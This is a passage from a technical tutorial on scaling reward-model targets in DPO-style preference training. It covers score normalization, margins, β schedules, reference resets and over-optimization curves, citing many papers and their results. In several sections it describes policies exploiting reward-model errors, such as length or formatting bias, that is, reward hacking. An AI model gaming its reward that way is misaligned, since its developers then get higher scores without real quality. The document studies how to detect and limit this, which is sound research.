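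Dividing by a separate standard deviation for each prompt has a much larger effect. Suppose three responses to one prompt score 0, 5 and 10, and three responses to another score 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2. The standard deviations are 4.08 and 0.082. After division, the gap between the best and worst response is 2.45 for both prompts, although the first gap was originally 50 times the second. The original gap of 0.2 is only about three rounding steps in bfloat16, so the division could turn rounding error into a large difference between targets.

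GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the reinforcement learning algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, normalizes rewards by their standard deviation within each prompt's group of responses. Sun and colleagues suggest that the softmax in online backward KL has a similar normalizing effect, but they didn't test division by a standard deviation. For offline targets, a reason not to divide prompt by prompt is that it removes the difference between narrow and wide wins, which the targets were supposed to preserve.

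### The log-sigmoid transform

With a constant multiplier, the step from a very good response to a slightly better one can count as much as the step from a bad response to a decent one. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, replace the score with

u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x))

Here r_ref(x) is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. They call a response good if a rater would prefer it to the reference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a response is good is σ(r − r_ref). They want a policy that multiplies each response's starting probability by its probability of being good, with the latter raised to a power that controls the strength of training. The KL-penalized objective produces exactly this policy if the reward is the log of the probability of being good.

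The transformed score u rises almost point for point with the raw score r when r is far below the reference score, but hardly rises when r is far above it. Suppose two responses would beat the reference response 99 and 99.9 percent of the time. Their raw scores differ by 2.3, so with a KL coefficient of 1, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the better one by 10. Training on the transformed scores multiplies them by only 1.01. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues doubt that a reward model can reliably tell such responses apart. If it can't, the tenfold shift would mostly reflect noise.

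The transform only works if the developer subtracts a reference score for each prompt. The two replies to the person panicking about a presentation have scores of 2.0 and 1.0, and log σ of those scores differs by 0.19. Adding 10 to both scores leaves the Bradley-Terry predictions unchanged but shrinks the transformed gap to 0.00001. Subtracting 10 from the original scores instead widens it to almost 1. The arbitrary prompt offset affects the gap under any nonlinear transform, but not when the scores are multiplied by a constant.

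Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tested the method with PPO on a small PaLM 2 policy, using reward models of 220 million parameters for helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness, they set the reference to the 85th percentile of scores among 64 responses from the starting policy. For harmlessness, they used variations on "I can't answer that" as the reference. The transformed rewards gave a better trade-off between win rate and drift from the starting policy, as measured by both a larger reward model and a prompted PaLM 2 judge. When they combined the two goals, the policies trained on untransformed rewards got worse at high KL divergence from the starting policy, a sign of over-optimization.

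The combination works better because a sum of transformed scores favours responses that are good on every measure. Suppose one response beats the reference response 90 percent of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another does so 45 percent of the time on one measure and 99 percent on the other. Their raw scores have the same total, but adding the transformed scores favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8.

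A developer could also transform the scores before computing offline targets. In the earlier example of 20 scored responses, the reference score would be the 85th percentile, which was 12. The transform would shrink the gap between responses scoring 16 and 4 from 12 to 8.0, and the gap between responses scoring 16 and 12 from 4 to 0.7. The curve bends only within a few points of the reference score, so the scores need to be on roughly the right scale first. If they are overconfident, most responses lie on the straight or flat part of the curve. The PPO results don't establish whether the transform helps offline.

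### A margin for each pair

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, keep the DPO loss but subtract a margin:

loss = −log σ(z − m), where m = α · f(score gap)

The function f increases with the score gap, and α controls its strength. Unlike an RPO target, the margin m doesn't set a stopping point for the policy. The loss pushes z up with weight σ(m − z), which is still 0.5 when z reaches m and keeps shrinking as z grows. A wide score gap therefore makes DPO push harder and for longer, but nothing in the loss brings z back down if it overshoots.

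Amini and colleagues mostly used the logarithm for f. Gaps of 17.93 and 4.88 then give margins of 2.9 and 1.6, so a much larger gap raises the margin only a little. A gap below 1 gives a negative margin, and at a gap of 0.5 the initial push is 0.33 instead of DPO's 0.5. The reward model's scale still matters, because multiplying all the scores by 10 would add 2.3 to every margin.

"Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset" first tests its method by training GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier to score responses. The paper runs each method at 14 values of β with two random seeds, and counts a run among the best if no other run beats it on both reward and drift from the original model. DPO with an offset produced all of the best runs with 5,000 preference pairs, 66 percent with 7,500, and all of them with 10,000. When the task was to train a 2.7-billion-parameter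 model to avoid toxic text, DPO with an offset produced all of the best runs with 8,000 and 9,000 pairs but 57 percent with 10,000. With the two smaller toxicity datasets, it cut toxicity by almost half, while DPO barely reduced it.

In the film review test, the classifier's scores ran from 0 to 2, with negative reviews at or below 0.5 and positive ones at or above 1.5. The margin, which was the logarithm of the gap between two scores, was therefore −0.7 or less for reviews with the same sentiment and between 0 and 0.7 for reviews with opposite sentiments. Much of the benefit may have come from training the policy less strongly to separate reviews with similar scores. The logarithm also did better than the raw gap. The policy reached a reward of about 0.8 at a KL of 0.4 with the logarithm, but needed a KL of about 1 with the raw gap.

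Results on summarization were less clear. Amini and colleagues took margins from human quality ratings and had GPT-4 compare the offset version with DPO on 100 prompts. The offset version won 51, 50, 62, 48 and 57 percent of comparisons at five sampling temperatures. The standard error is about 5 points, so only the 62 percent result is more than two standard errors from an even split.

*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) derives the margin from the policy instead. Its method, γ-PO, compares the policy's implicit reward gaps within each training batch. It raises the margin for pairs with large gaps and lowers it for pairs with small or negative gaps, while a penalty keeps the margins near a common starting value. The reward model, ArmoRM, only picks the best and worst of five responses, and the size of its score gap does not enter the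 loss. The margins also change as the policy learns.

Sun, Wu and colleagues averaged results from AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, another benchmark with a language-model judge. Adding γ-PO to DPO raised the average for all four policies they tested, from 40.7 to 42.0 for Llama 3, 19.9 to 21.0 for Mistral, 64.6 to 67.6 for Gemma 2, and 39.5 to 45.7 for Qwen 2.5. Adding it to SimPO raised the average by 2 to 6 points. When they flipped 20 percent of the labels at random, γ-PO raised SimPO's average from 23.1 to 24.7, just above the 24.1 and 24.4 of two other methods for noisy labels.

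It is unclear how much of the 2-point gain comes from adapting the margin. In the plot for the Mistral policy, the margin varies only from about 0.23 to 0.28, which changes the initial push by about 0.01. Such a small change seems unlikely to explain the gain. Extra tuning or ordinary variation between runs may account for part of it.

### A scale for each prompt

People may agree that one answer to a factual question is better but disagree about two poems, even when the poems differ just as much in quality. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, add a noise scale q for each prompt. A larger q means less predictable preferences. They test two ways of combining it with a margin m:

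- **Scaling the reward gap only:** z/q − m
- **Scaling the whole difference:** (z − m)/q

Each expression replaces z in the DPO loss. With m = 1 and q = 2, the first is positive only when z exceeds 2, so a noisy prompt requires a wider gap. The second is positive when z exceeds 1, whatever q is, and a noisy prompt only produces a weaker update.

Most prompts have a single pair, which is too little data to estimate q for each prompt. Khorasani and colleagues therefore split the prompts into five groups and trained five temporary policies, each on four of the groups. Each policy scored the pairs in the group it was not trained on. The researchers then fitted a small network to predict q from the prompt, keeping q between 0.5 and 2, and froze the network before training the final policy.

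Their margins came from human ratings of preference strength in HelpSteer3. They trained two Llama policies and had Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B compare each one with a DPO-trained policy on 800 prompts. The 95 percent intervals extend about 3.4 points either way:

| Method | Win rate against DPO, 1B policy (%) | Win rate against DPO, 8B policy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Margin from human ratings, no prompt scale | 50.6 | 54.8 |
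| DPO with an offset | 51.4 | 52.8 |
| γ-PO added to DPO | 54.6 | 49.8 |
| SimPO | 51.2 | 58.9 |
| Prompt scale on the reward gap only | 56.9 | 53.3 |
| Prompt scale on the whole difference | 55.9 | 55.8 |
| Same, with implicit rewards divided by response length | 61.5 | 65.3 |

DPO with an offset shows no clear advantage for either policy, and γ-PO shows a clear advantage only for the smaller policy. The researchers didn't retune every competing method, so these figures may understate how well the older methods can perform.

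For the larger policy, the learned scale raises the win rate by only a point over the fixed margin when implicit rewards are not divided by length. With that division, setting q to 1 for every prompt lowers the win rate from 65.3 to 56.6 percent. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the full method had a length-controlled win rate of 21.6 percent, compared with 17.8 with q fixed at 1 and 16.4 for DPO. All of these results come from one training seed, and the five temporary policies require extra compute. Khorasani and colleagues also warn that q may reflect errors in those policies instead of human disagreement.

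If developers replace the human ratings with reward-model gaps, comparisons within a prompt can't separate the scale from the reward gaps. Khorasani and colleagues prove that this separation is possible only if the margins can't be written as differences between fixed numbers, one for each response. Human ratings can meet this condition. If a rater prefers A to B by 1, B to C by 1 and A to C by 1, no three numbers fit, because the first two margins imply a gap of 2 between A and C. Reward-model gaps never meet the condition, because they are differences between fixed scores. A network that pools information across prompts may still find a useful scale, but scoring more responses per prompt wouldn't solve the problem. Taking the logarithm of each gap could, because the logarithms generally can't be written as differences between fixed numbers.

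### Targets for single responses

Matching a gap fixes the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, but not the probabilities themselves. Suppose the reference model gives two responses a probability of 0.10 each, and the target is to make the chosen one 2.7 times as likely as the rejected one. Probabilities of 0.27 and 0.10 satisfy this, but so do 0.027 and 0.010. In the second case, both responses have become less likely, and the lost probability has gone to text that isn't in the dataset.

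*Reward Alignment Optimization* (Li, Leng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving each response its own target probability, computed from an explicit reward model. The formula derived above gives this probability once Z(x) is known. Computing Z(x) directly isn't feasible, but adding one response token to the prompt gives a new prompt, and Z(x) is the average of Z over all such prompts, weighted by the reference model's probabilities. Li and colleagues use a property of this kind, which they call prefix consistency, to separate reward differences from the terms that depend only on the prompt. They report that the method prevents the probability of preferred responses from falling and outperforms existing direct methods on several base models.

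Pointwise targets are more sensitive to the arbitrary offset in a prompt's scores. Adding 10 to every score for a prompt changes nothing if the estimate of Z(x) rises to match. If it doesn't, training pushes up the probability of all the dataset's responses to that prompt, good or bad.

### Conditioning the policy on the score

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs*, put the score in the policy's input instead of the loss. They argue that DPO teaches a policy to unlearn good responses that lost narrowly and to favour poor responses that won. Their method relabels the preference pairs with quality scores, so the policy learns what responses of different quality look like.

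Suppose two responses score 9 and 8. The first is the better match when the prompt specifies a quality of 9, and the second is when it specifies 8. The policy can then learn from both without treating the second as a failure. After training, the developer requests the highest quality. Zhang and colleagues report consistent and considerable gains over DPO across models and benchmarks, and their ablations indicate that the extra training examples don't explain the whole gain.

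Zhang and colleagues designed the method for scores from judge models, whose ratings are meant to be comparable across prompts. Scores from Bradley-Terry models such as Skywork-Reward aren't comparable in this way, so a developer using one might do better to condition on a response's rank among several answers to the same prompt.

### When large errors become large targets

The size of a score gap is informative only if the scores are calibrated. In the invented audit from the section on checking labels, people agreed with the reward model on 82 percent of pairs with a gap of 6. The other 18 percent get an equally large target in the wrong direction. At the start of training, DPO gives each of these mislabeled pairs the same push as any other pair, while the squared distance gives it 12 times the push of a pair with a gap of 0.5. With backward KL, the factor is about 4 when η is 1 and about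 8 when η is 0.4. Lowering η shrinks every target, but it also gives the pairs with the widest gaps, including the mislabeled ones, a larger share of the training signal.

Scaled targets also spread surface biases to more pairs than DPO does. If bold text adds 0.9 points to a response's score, it shifts the target in every pair where only one response uses bold text, even when the label is correct. With β at 0.1, this multiplies the target odds favoring the bold response by about 2.5 when η is 0.1 and by about 8,000 when η is 1.

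One protection is to take the targets from the audit instead of multiplying the gaps. If people agree with the reward model on a share c of the pairs in a band, the matching target is log(c / (1 − c)):

| Score gap | Observed agreement (%) | Target from multiplying by 0.4 | Target from observed agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 1.5 | 65 | 0.6 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 77 | 1.2 | 1.21 |
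| 6 | 82 | 2.4 | 1.52 |

The two sets of targets match in every band but the last, where the observed agreement limits how much the policy can learn from the reward model's most extreme scores. This amounts to cDPO with a separate value of c for each band. It is based on the formulas above, not an experiment, so it needs to be compared with plain DPO on the same pairs. Any other use of the score gap needs the same comparison, because correct gaps didn't improve on DPO in the simulation by Sun and colleagues.

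## Changing the scale during training

The methods in the previous section keep the target scale η fixed for the whole run. A schedule changes η, β or another reward weight during training. A developer might start with small targets so that the policy changes slowly at first, or start with large targets and shrink them before the policy has fitted too many of the reward model's mistakes. There is little direct evidence for either plan. The experiments below change β, the reference model, the labels or the weights of rule-based rewards, but none changes η while a policy trains on reward-model score gaps.

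### When a schedule can change the result

The argument here is mathematical rather than empirical. Suppose the dataset is fixed, every target is finite, and training continues until the policy fits all of them. Each pair's log-ratio gap then equals η/β times its score gap, so only the final values of η and β matter. A run that raised η from 0.1 to 0.4 would end with the same gap on every pair as a run that held η at 0.4, but the two policies could still differ on responses outside the dataset.

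Most real runs break at least one of these conditions. Training often stops before the policy has fitted every gap, so earlier targets still influence the final policy. Learning rate decay strengthens this effect. Developers commonly warm up the learning rate over the first 10 percent of steps, then lower it to zero along a cosine curve. With this schedule, about 78 percent of the summed learning rate falls in the first half of training and only 3 percent in the last quarter, so changing η that late can have very little effect.

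A simple calculation shows how large the effect can be. Assume that training uses the squared distance, and that each update closes a share of the remaining distance in proportion to the learning rate. Set the total so that the policy gets 95 percent of the way to a constant target. The table shows the final log-ratio gap as a percentage of the final target:

| Schedule for η | Constant learning rate | Cosine decay, no warm-up |
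|---|---|---|
| Constant | 95 | 95 |
| Rises in a straight line from zero | 68 | 44 |
| Falls in a straight line from twice the final value | 122 | 146 |

All three schedules end at the same η/β, but with cosine decay the falling schedule moves the policy more than three times as far as the rising one.

The policy may also be unable to fit every target, because it uses the same parameters for all the pairs and some targets conflict. The resulting fit then depends on how much weight each pair gets. With the backward KL distance, this weight depends on η and β separately, so two schedules that end at the same ratio can produce different fits.

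In online training, the policy learns from responses it generates. A high η/β early on pushes the policy toward responses the reward model scores highly, and the changed policy then generates the next batch. Different schedules therefore produce different training data, and training for longer won't necessarily make the resulting policies converge.

However, GRPO cancels η because it divides rewards by their standard deviation within each prompt's group of responses. A developer using GRPO can still schedule β or the relative weights of several rewards.

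### Why DPO depends on the whole path

DPO has no finite target unless the data contain conflicting labels for the same pair. Training runs with different β schedules therefore have no common endpoint, even if the schedules finish at the same β.

For a pair with log-ratio gap h, DPO pushes h upward with strength β · σ(−βh). The table compares two values of β:

| Log-ratio gap h | Push at β = 0.1 | Push at β = 0.05 |
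|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.025 |
| 50 | 0.0007 | 0.0038 |

Halving β halves the gradient from a pair that the policy hasn't started to learn, but multiplies the gradient by almost six for a pair it already separates widely. Lowering β partway through a run therefore makes pairs that had nearly stopped contributing matter again, and raising it does the opposite.

### Three fixed schedules for beta

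The three usual shapes appear in Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*. Let t count the updates from 0 to T − 1, and let f = t / (T − 1) be the fraction of training completed:

linear: β_t = β_0 + f · (β_end − β_0)

cosine: β_t = β_0 + ½ · (1 − cos(πf)) · (β_end − β_0)

exponential: β_t = exp(log β_0 + f · (log β_end − log β_0))

If β falls from 0.1 to 0.05, the schedules give these values:

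| Training completed | Linear | Cosine | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.0875 | 0.0927 | 0.0841 |
| One half | 0.0750 | 0.0750 | 0.0707 |
| Three quarters | 0.0625 | 0.0573 | 0.0595 |

The cosine schedule changes β slowly at the start and end, while the exponential schedule lowers it by the same percentage at every step. The same formulas work for η. But the target log-ratio gap is proportional to η/β, so a linear fall in β is not equivalent to a linear rise in η. Halfway through the linear schedule for β, the target has risen by only a third, and by the end it has doubled.

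### Adjusting beta by feedback

Qu and colleagues compared these schedules with a rule that sets β from the state of training. Their method, LSC-DPO (learning-signal-controlled DPO), tracks σ(−z), the weight that DPO gives a pair whose implicit reward gap is z. Instead of letting this weight shrink as the policy learns, the method tries to hold it near a chosen level in four steps:

1. Average the log-ratio gap over the current batch to get m.
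2. Compute z = β · m and compare it with a target z*.
3. Multiply β by exp(−a · (z − z*)), where a controls how fast β reacts.
4. Update the policy with the DPO loss at the current β.

β keeps its starting value until σ(−z) falls to a threshold, when the rule takes effect. Qu and colleagues write the reaction rate a as η, which is unrelated to the target scale.

For the Llama policy, β started at 0.01, with z* set to 0.40 and a to 0.1. If m reaches 65, z is 0.65, and the rule multiplies β by exp(−0.025), a cut of about 2.5 percent. If m stayed at 65, β would settle at 0.40 / 65, or about 0.006. If m keeps growing, β has to keep falling. The rule is stable near its target only if a · z* is below 2, so a must be below 5 here. In tests at a = 5, the signal fluctuated widely, and at a = 8 the rule failed to track the target reliably.

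The main comparison started from Llama3-8B, fine-tuned on chat data and then trained on UltraFeedback for one pass. The fixed schedules used the same first and last values of β as LSC-DPO. These are AlpacaEval 2 win rates in percent:

| Method | Length-controlled | Raw |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, constant β | 19.2 | 17.7 |
| Linear schedule | 19.7 | 18.4 |
| Cosine schedule | 19.1 | 18.1 |
| Exponential schedule | 20.3 | 18.5 |
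| LSC-DPO | 22.7 | 21.1 |

Win rates in these experiments typically have a standard error of 1.0 to 1.2 points, so none of the fixed schedules clearly differs from a constant β. LSC-DPO leads the best fixed schedule by 2.4 points. If the errors were independent, that difference would have a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the result is promising but not conclusive.

The choice of z* matters more than the choice between fixed schedules. Llama's length-controlled win rate was 19.5 percent at z* = 0.70 but 4.3 percent at z* = 0.20, below the 6.8 percent it scored before preference training. A low target makes the rule cut β sooner and further, which may have let the policy drift too far. Qu and colleagues narrowed the range of z* on separate data, but their headline figures use the value that scored best on AlpacaEval 2 for each policy (0.40 for Llama and 0.35 for Qwen3-8B). If the targets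 were swapped, each policy would gain only 1.7 points over DPO.

It is also unclear whether feedback itself produced the gain. LSC-DPO holds β constant at first and then changes it, which none of the three fixed schedules does, so the timing of the changes may explain the gain. A developer could test this by recording the values of β from an LSC-DPO run and replaying them as a fixed schedule in a second run. A lower constant β might also produce the same gain. DPO did best at 0.01, the lowest of the five starting values tested, and the comparison includes no constant β below that. However, the fixed schedules ended at the same β as LSC-DPO and gained little, which is evidence against this explanation.

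Starting β at 0.80 instead of 0.01 lowered the win rate from 22.7 to 15.2 percent, even though the feedback rule later brought the signal to a similar level. A large β makes the signal fall quickly at the start, so the policy receives less in total. Qu and colleagues added up the shortfall and spread it over the remaining steps by lowering z* from 0.400 to 0.324, which raised the win rate to 19.7 percent. This supports the derivation above, since under DPO the early part of the path still matters after β has been corrected.

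AlpacaEval 2 may not be representative. Qu and colleagues re-tested another group's released Llama checkpoints on Arena-Hard with a newer judge model, and the DPO policy scored 16.3 percent, while the model it started from scored 26.4 percent. They left Arena-Hard out of their main evaluation, partly because the original judge is no longer available.

The experiment tests schedules for β on UltraFeedback's binary labels, not schedules for the size of a reward-model target.

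### Weakening the KL penalty or resetting the reference

Online training offers a test closer to reward-model targets, because the policy trains directly on the scores. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy to summarize Reddit posts. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 supplied the gold scores and labelled about 278,000 pairs. A smaller reward model learned from those labels, and the policy trained on the smaller model's scores. The training algorithm was a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the scale of the scores still affected training.

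The study was about reference resets, in which the current policy becomes the new reference model every 200 steps. The KL penalty then measures drift from the latest reference instead of the original model. In theory, a run that resets divide into k periods, each with penalty coefficient β, has the same optimal policy as a run without resets whose coefficient is β/k. If each period reaches its optimum, it multiplies the probability of a response with reward r by a factor proportional to exp(r/β). After k periods, the total factor is proportional to exp(k · r/β), the same as for a single period with coefficient β/k.

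This suggests a simpler method of keeping the original reference and dividing the initial β by the number of the current period. Starting at 0.3, β would fall to 0.15, 0.1, 0.075 and then 0.06. If resets helped only by letting the policy move further, this schedule should work equally well.

Ackermann and colleagues ran that comparison on Pythia 1B, a small language model. The schedule clearly did better than a constant penalty but worse than reference resets. They show the result as a plot for this one policy, so the size of each difference is uncertain.

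After each reset, the reward rises quickly, as does the gradient norm, a measure of how strongly the reward pulls on the policy's parameters. Later in the period, the gradient norm falls, and the reward model's errors on the policy's own responses become less severe, as measured against the gold scores. Ackermann and colleagues argue that the reward model is more accurate at this stage because the policy has settled in a flatter region, where small changes in its parameters don't cause large changes in reward. Sharp peaks in the reward are more likely to be mistakes that the policy can exploit. A reset then anchors the policy in the flatter region, whereas the schedule weakens the pull toward the original model without holding the policy there.

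One observation supports this account. After 1,200 steps, a run with resets and β at 0.3 earned about as much reward from the training reward model as a run without resets and with β at 0.06. Its gold score was significantly higher, so the two runs had learned different policies. The link to flatness is less certain, because the mathematical argument assumes continuous actions instead of text, and a reward model could also be flat in regions where its scores are wrong.

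The benefit of resets varied with the training method. These are win rates in percent against reference summaries, according to the gold reward model:

| Policy | DPO | DPO with resets | GRPO variant | GRPO variant with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 45.9 | 45.5 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.0 | 66.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 48.5 | 49.7 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 71.6 | 73.4 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

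Resets substantially improved three of the four policies in online training but hardly changed the DPO results. On a second task, following general instructions, an ordinary KL penalty beat resets for two of three policy sizes. The evidence for resets is therefore strongest for online summarization, and it gives little reason to expect them to help in offline training.

Resetting the reference to the current model while matching score gaps also changes the scale, because every implicit reward gap returns to zero. If η and β stay the same, fitting the targets again adds another η/β times the score gap to the log-ratio gap measured from the original model. Three training periods with η/β = 1, with a reset between each, therefore have the same total target as one period with η/β = 3.

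### Updating the labels during training

A schedule for η changes every target by the same factor. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) instead change each pair's label depending on how the policy responds to it. They are concerned with responses that the dataset rarely compares, because a good response may lose its only comparison by chance, and the policy then unlearns something it was doing well.

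Their theory treats each response as having its own adjustable parameter. Let d be the gap between two responses' parameters, so that σ(d) is the policy's own predicted chance that the first response wins. Let p be the share of comparisons that the first response won in the dataset, with p above one half. The label l starts at 1, which means full trust in the data. After each update, the method computes the label at which the policy would stop moving, then shifts l part of the way toward it:

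stationary label = (σ(d) − (1 − p)) / (p − (1 − p))

new l = (1 − γ) · l + γ · stationary label

The constant γ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the label moves toward its stationary value. When a pair occurs once, p is 1 and that value is σ(d), the policy's current preference probability. Suppose d is 0 and γ is 0.1. The push on the pair starts in proportion to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and shrinks by at least 10 percent per step, so the total push is at most ten times the first. For a rare pair, each push is tiny, and the label reaches σ(d) before the policy has changed much. With a frequent pair, the policy changes faster than the label and learns the preference in the data. Rashidinejad and Tian prove that both outcomes follow when γ lies in a suitable range.

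They tested dynamic labels together with POWER, their own training objective, which divides each log-probability by the response's length and adds ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses. In two of the four set-ups, ArmoRM scored several responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the best and worst formed a pair. The figures are length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates in percent:

| Prompts for the ArmoRM-labelled pairs | DPO | POWER | POWER with dynamic labels |
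|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 40.9 | 43.5 | 47.2 |
| UltraFeedback | 44.2 | 46.9 | 49.0 |

Dynamic labels added 3.6 and 2.0 points here, and 2.0 and 3.3 points in the two set-ups that used existing preference data. All four Arena-Hard results also improved, by 1.3 to 3.5 points. These are the most relevant gains in this section for a developer with reward-model labels, although the main comparison adds dynamic labels only to POWER, not to DPO.

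The method targets chance errors in sparse data. It would offer little protection against a systematic error, such as a reward model's preference for bold text, because the policy would learn it like any other frequent preference. Rashidinejad and Tian leave the interaction between statistical errors and a wrongly specified reward to future work.

### Staged weights for rule-based rewards

Staged weights can also shift training from one goal to another. In *ToolRL*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) trained language models to call software tools, using rules instead of a reward model to assign rewards. One rule gives up to 1 point for correct format, and another gives between −3 and 3 points for the choice of tools and settings. The paper reports that changing the scale of the rewards during training helps models move smoothly from simple to complex behaviour.

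Another schedule in the same paper rewarded longer reasoning and gradually doubled the length needed for full reward. This lowered the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on a tool-use benchmark from 46.2 to 28.5 percent, compared with 33.2 percent when the required length stayed fixed. A schedule can't fix a reward that targets the wrong behavior. With rule-based rewards, a developer knows what each reward measures. A reward model such as Skywork-Reward combines helpfulness, accuracy and style in one score, so a schedule for η scales the useful preferences and the biases together.

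### Why beta schedules are not evidence about eta

Lowering β and raising η both increase the target log-ratio gap. With the squared distance and the Adam optimizer, halving β has nearly the same effect as doubling η. With backward KL, the two changes train the policy differently, so results for one do not necessarily apply to the other.

Suppose η and β are both 0.1, and the policy has already fitted two pairs with score gaps of 4.88 and 17.93, the realistic values from the previous section. Either doubling η or halving β doubles the target log-ratio gap for both pairs. However, the wider pair then pushes the policy 1.1 times as hard as the narrower one if η doubles, and 2.5 times as hard if β halves. If the wide gap is a reward-model mistake, halving β therefore gives that mistake a larger share of the training signal than doubling η does.

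The DPO experiments differ even more from this setting because DPO has no finite target. The online experiments use reward-model scores, but each change in the KL penalty also changes which responses the policy writes next. Neither set of experiments can establish how an offline policy would respond to a schedule for η.

### Raising or lowering the target

A developer might start with a small η and raise it during training out of caution. The first targets require only small changes, so the policy stays close to the reference model and a wrong label can't move it far. If the developer stops the run early, the largest targets never apply. But with backward KL, as the previous section explained, a small η also gives mislabelled pairs with wide gaps a larger share of the training signal. The low targets, which the policy soon reaches, limit the effect of wrong labels, but this protection disappears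 as η rises.

Lowering η during training speeds up early learning because the targets start large and push harder on every pair. Later, the target can fall below the gap the policy has already learned. A method that matches gaps then shrinks the learned gap, which DPO never does for a correctly ranked pair. This could partly undo an overreaction to a wrong label, but it also weakens correct preferences and may not restore the probabilities of responses outside the dataset.

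Whether raising or lowering η during training handles label errors better probably depends on the kind of error. If the policy learns patterns shared by many pairs before it memorizes isolated mistakes, lowering η would limit that memorization by making the targets small late in training. A preference for long answers is a shared pattern, so the policy would learn it quickly from large early targets, and raising η would only delay this.

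Neither schedule corrects a miscalibrated score gap. For pairs with a gap of 6, raising η from 0.1 to 0.4 moves the target from 0.6 to 2.4, and lowering η from 0.8 to 0.4 moves it from 4.8 to 2.4. In both cases, the final target is well above the 1.52 that the hypothetical audit supported.

A constant η is therefore the sensible default. A developer who wants to try a schedule should finish changing η by about the middle of training, while the learning rate is still high enough for the policy to respond, and should compare the schedule with more than one constant value of η. In the calculation at the start of this section, a rising schedule with cosine decay moved the policy only 44 percent of the way to its final target. If that policy performed better than one trained at the full η, the schedule might not be the reason, because a constant η a little under half as large would have moved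 the policy about as far.

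## Telling real improvement from a higher score

A developer comparing two values of η has to decide which one produces the better policy. The annotating reward model's average score is the easiest measure to obtain, but training aims to raise it, so it usually rises whether or not the responses improve. Early in training, the gold score tends to rise too. Over-optimization begins when the policy has moved so far from the reference model that the gold score starts to fall.

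Gao and colleagues distinguish several causes, two of which matter most here. One is that selecting for high scores also selects for error. Suppose each response's reward-model score is its gold score plus an independent error, both normally distributed, with variances of 1 and 0.5 respectively. A response that scores 3 points above average is then only 2 points better on average, because 1 / (1 + 0.5) of the difference is real. The other third of the apparent gain is error, but errors like these never make the gold score fall.

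Real quality falls only if the reward model's errors grow as the policy changes. If longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far past the point where extra length helps. The starting policy rarely writes answers that long, but after training, most of its answers may be.

### The shape of the curve

In their 2022 simulation, Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. They optimized against their smaller reward models, called proxies, in two ways, and each produced its own curve:

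best-of-n selection: gold gain = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d · (a − b · log d)

The constant a sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and b sets how soon it turns down. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5, a KL of 6.25, with a gain of 1.25. Doubling the KL to 12.5 lowers the gain to 1.04. For best-of-n, the KL is log n − (n − 1)/n, so this example peaks at about 1,400 samples per prompt. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it in a new experiment with n up to 60,000.

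Larger proxies and more training comparisons both led to higher gold scores, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a safe KL limit for one method doesn't carry over to the other. Like early stopping, a KL penalty changed how far the policy moved but not the gold score at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. The reference resets described in the previous section did better than a constant penalty.

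DPO follows a similar curve even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained summarization policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β. GPT-4 compared their summaries with those in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as KL increased, and the runs with weak KL constraints often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. IPO, which has a finite target, was less prone to this decline, and the smallest policy was the most prone.

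The training loss and the share of pairs that the policy's implicit reward ranked correctly both predicted the win rate poorly. A developer who watches only these numbers during offline training can therefore train well past the best checkpoint.

### How much optimization the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of dataset size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They imagine a large pool of responses whose gold rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p. A policy that has seen M comparisons and stays within a KL of K from a starting policy that ignores reward can gain at most

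gold gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The second limit comes from the number of responses in the data. M comparisons contain at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit any one prompt. The best of N draws from a normal distribution averages at most √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean, so a policy can't gain much more than that, with N ≈ 2pM, by choosing among the responses it knows something about.

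If p is 0.01, increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, only raises this ceiling on the possible gain from 2.3 to 4.2 standard deviations.

They therefore conclude that the optimization budget K should grow at the same rate as log(pM). A smaller budget leaves gains unused, and a larger one risks over-optimization. Their formula levels off but never falls, because it describes the best attainable result. The decline seen in over-optimization comes from proxies that misjudge unfamiliar responses.

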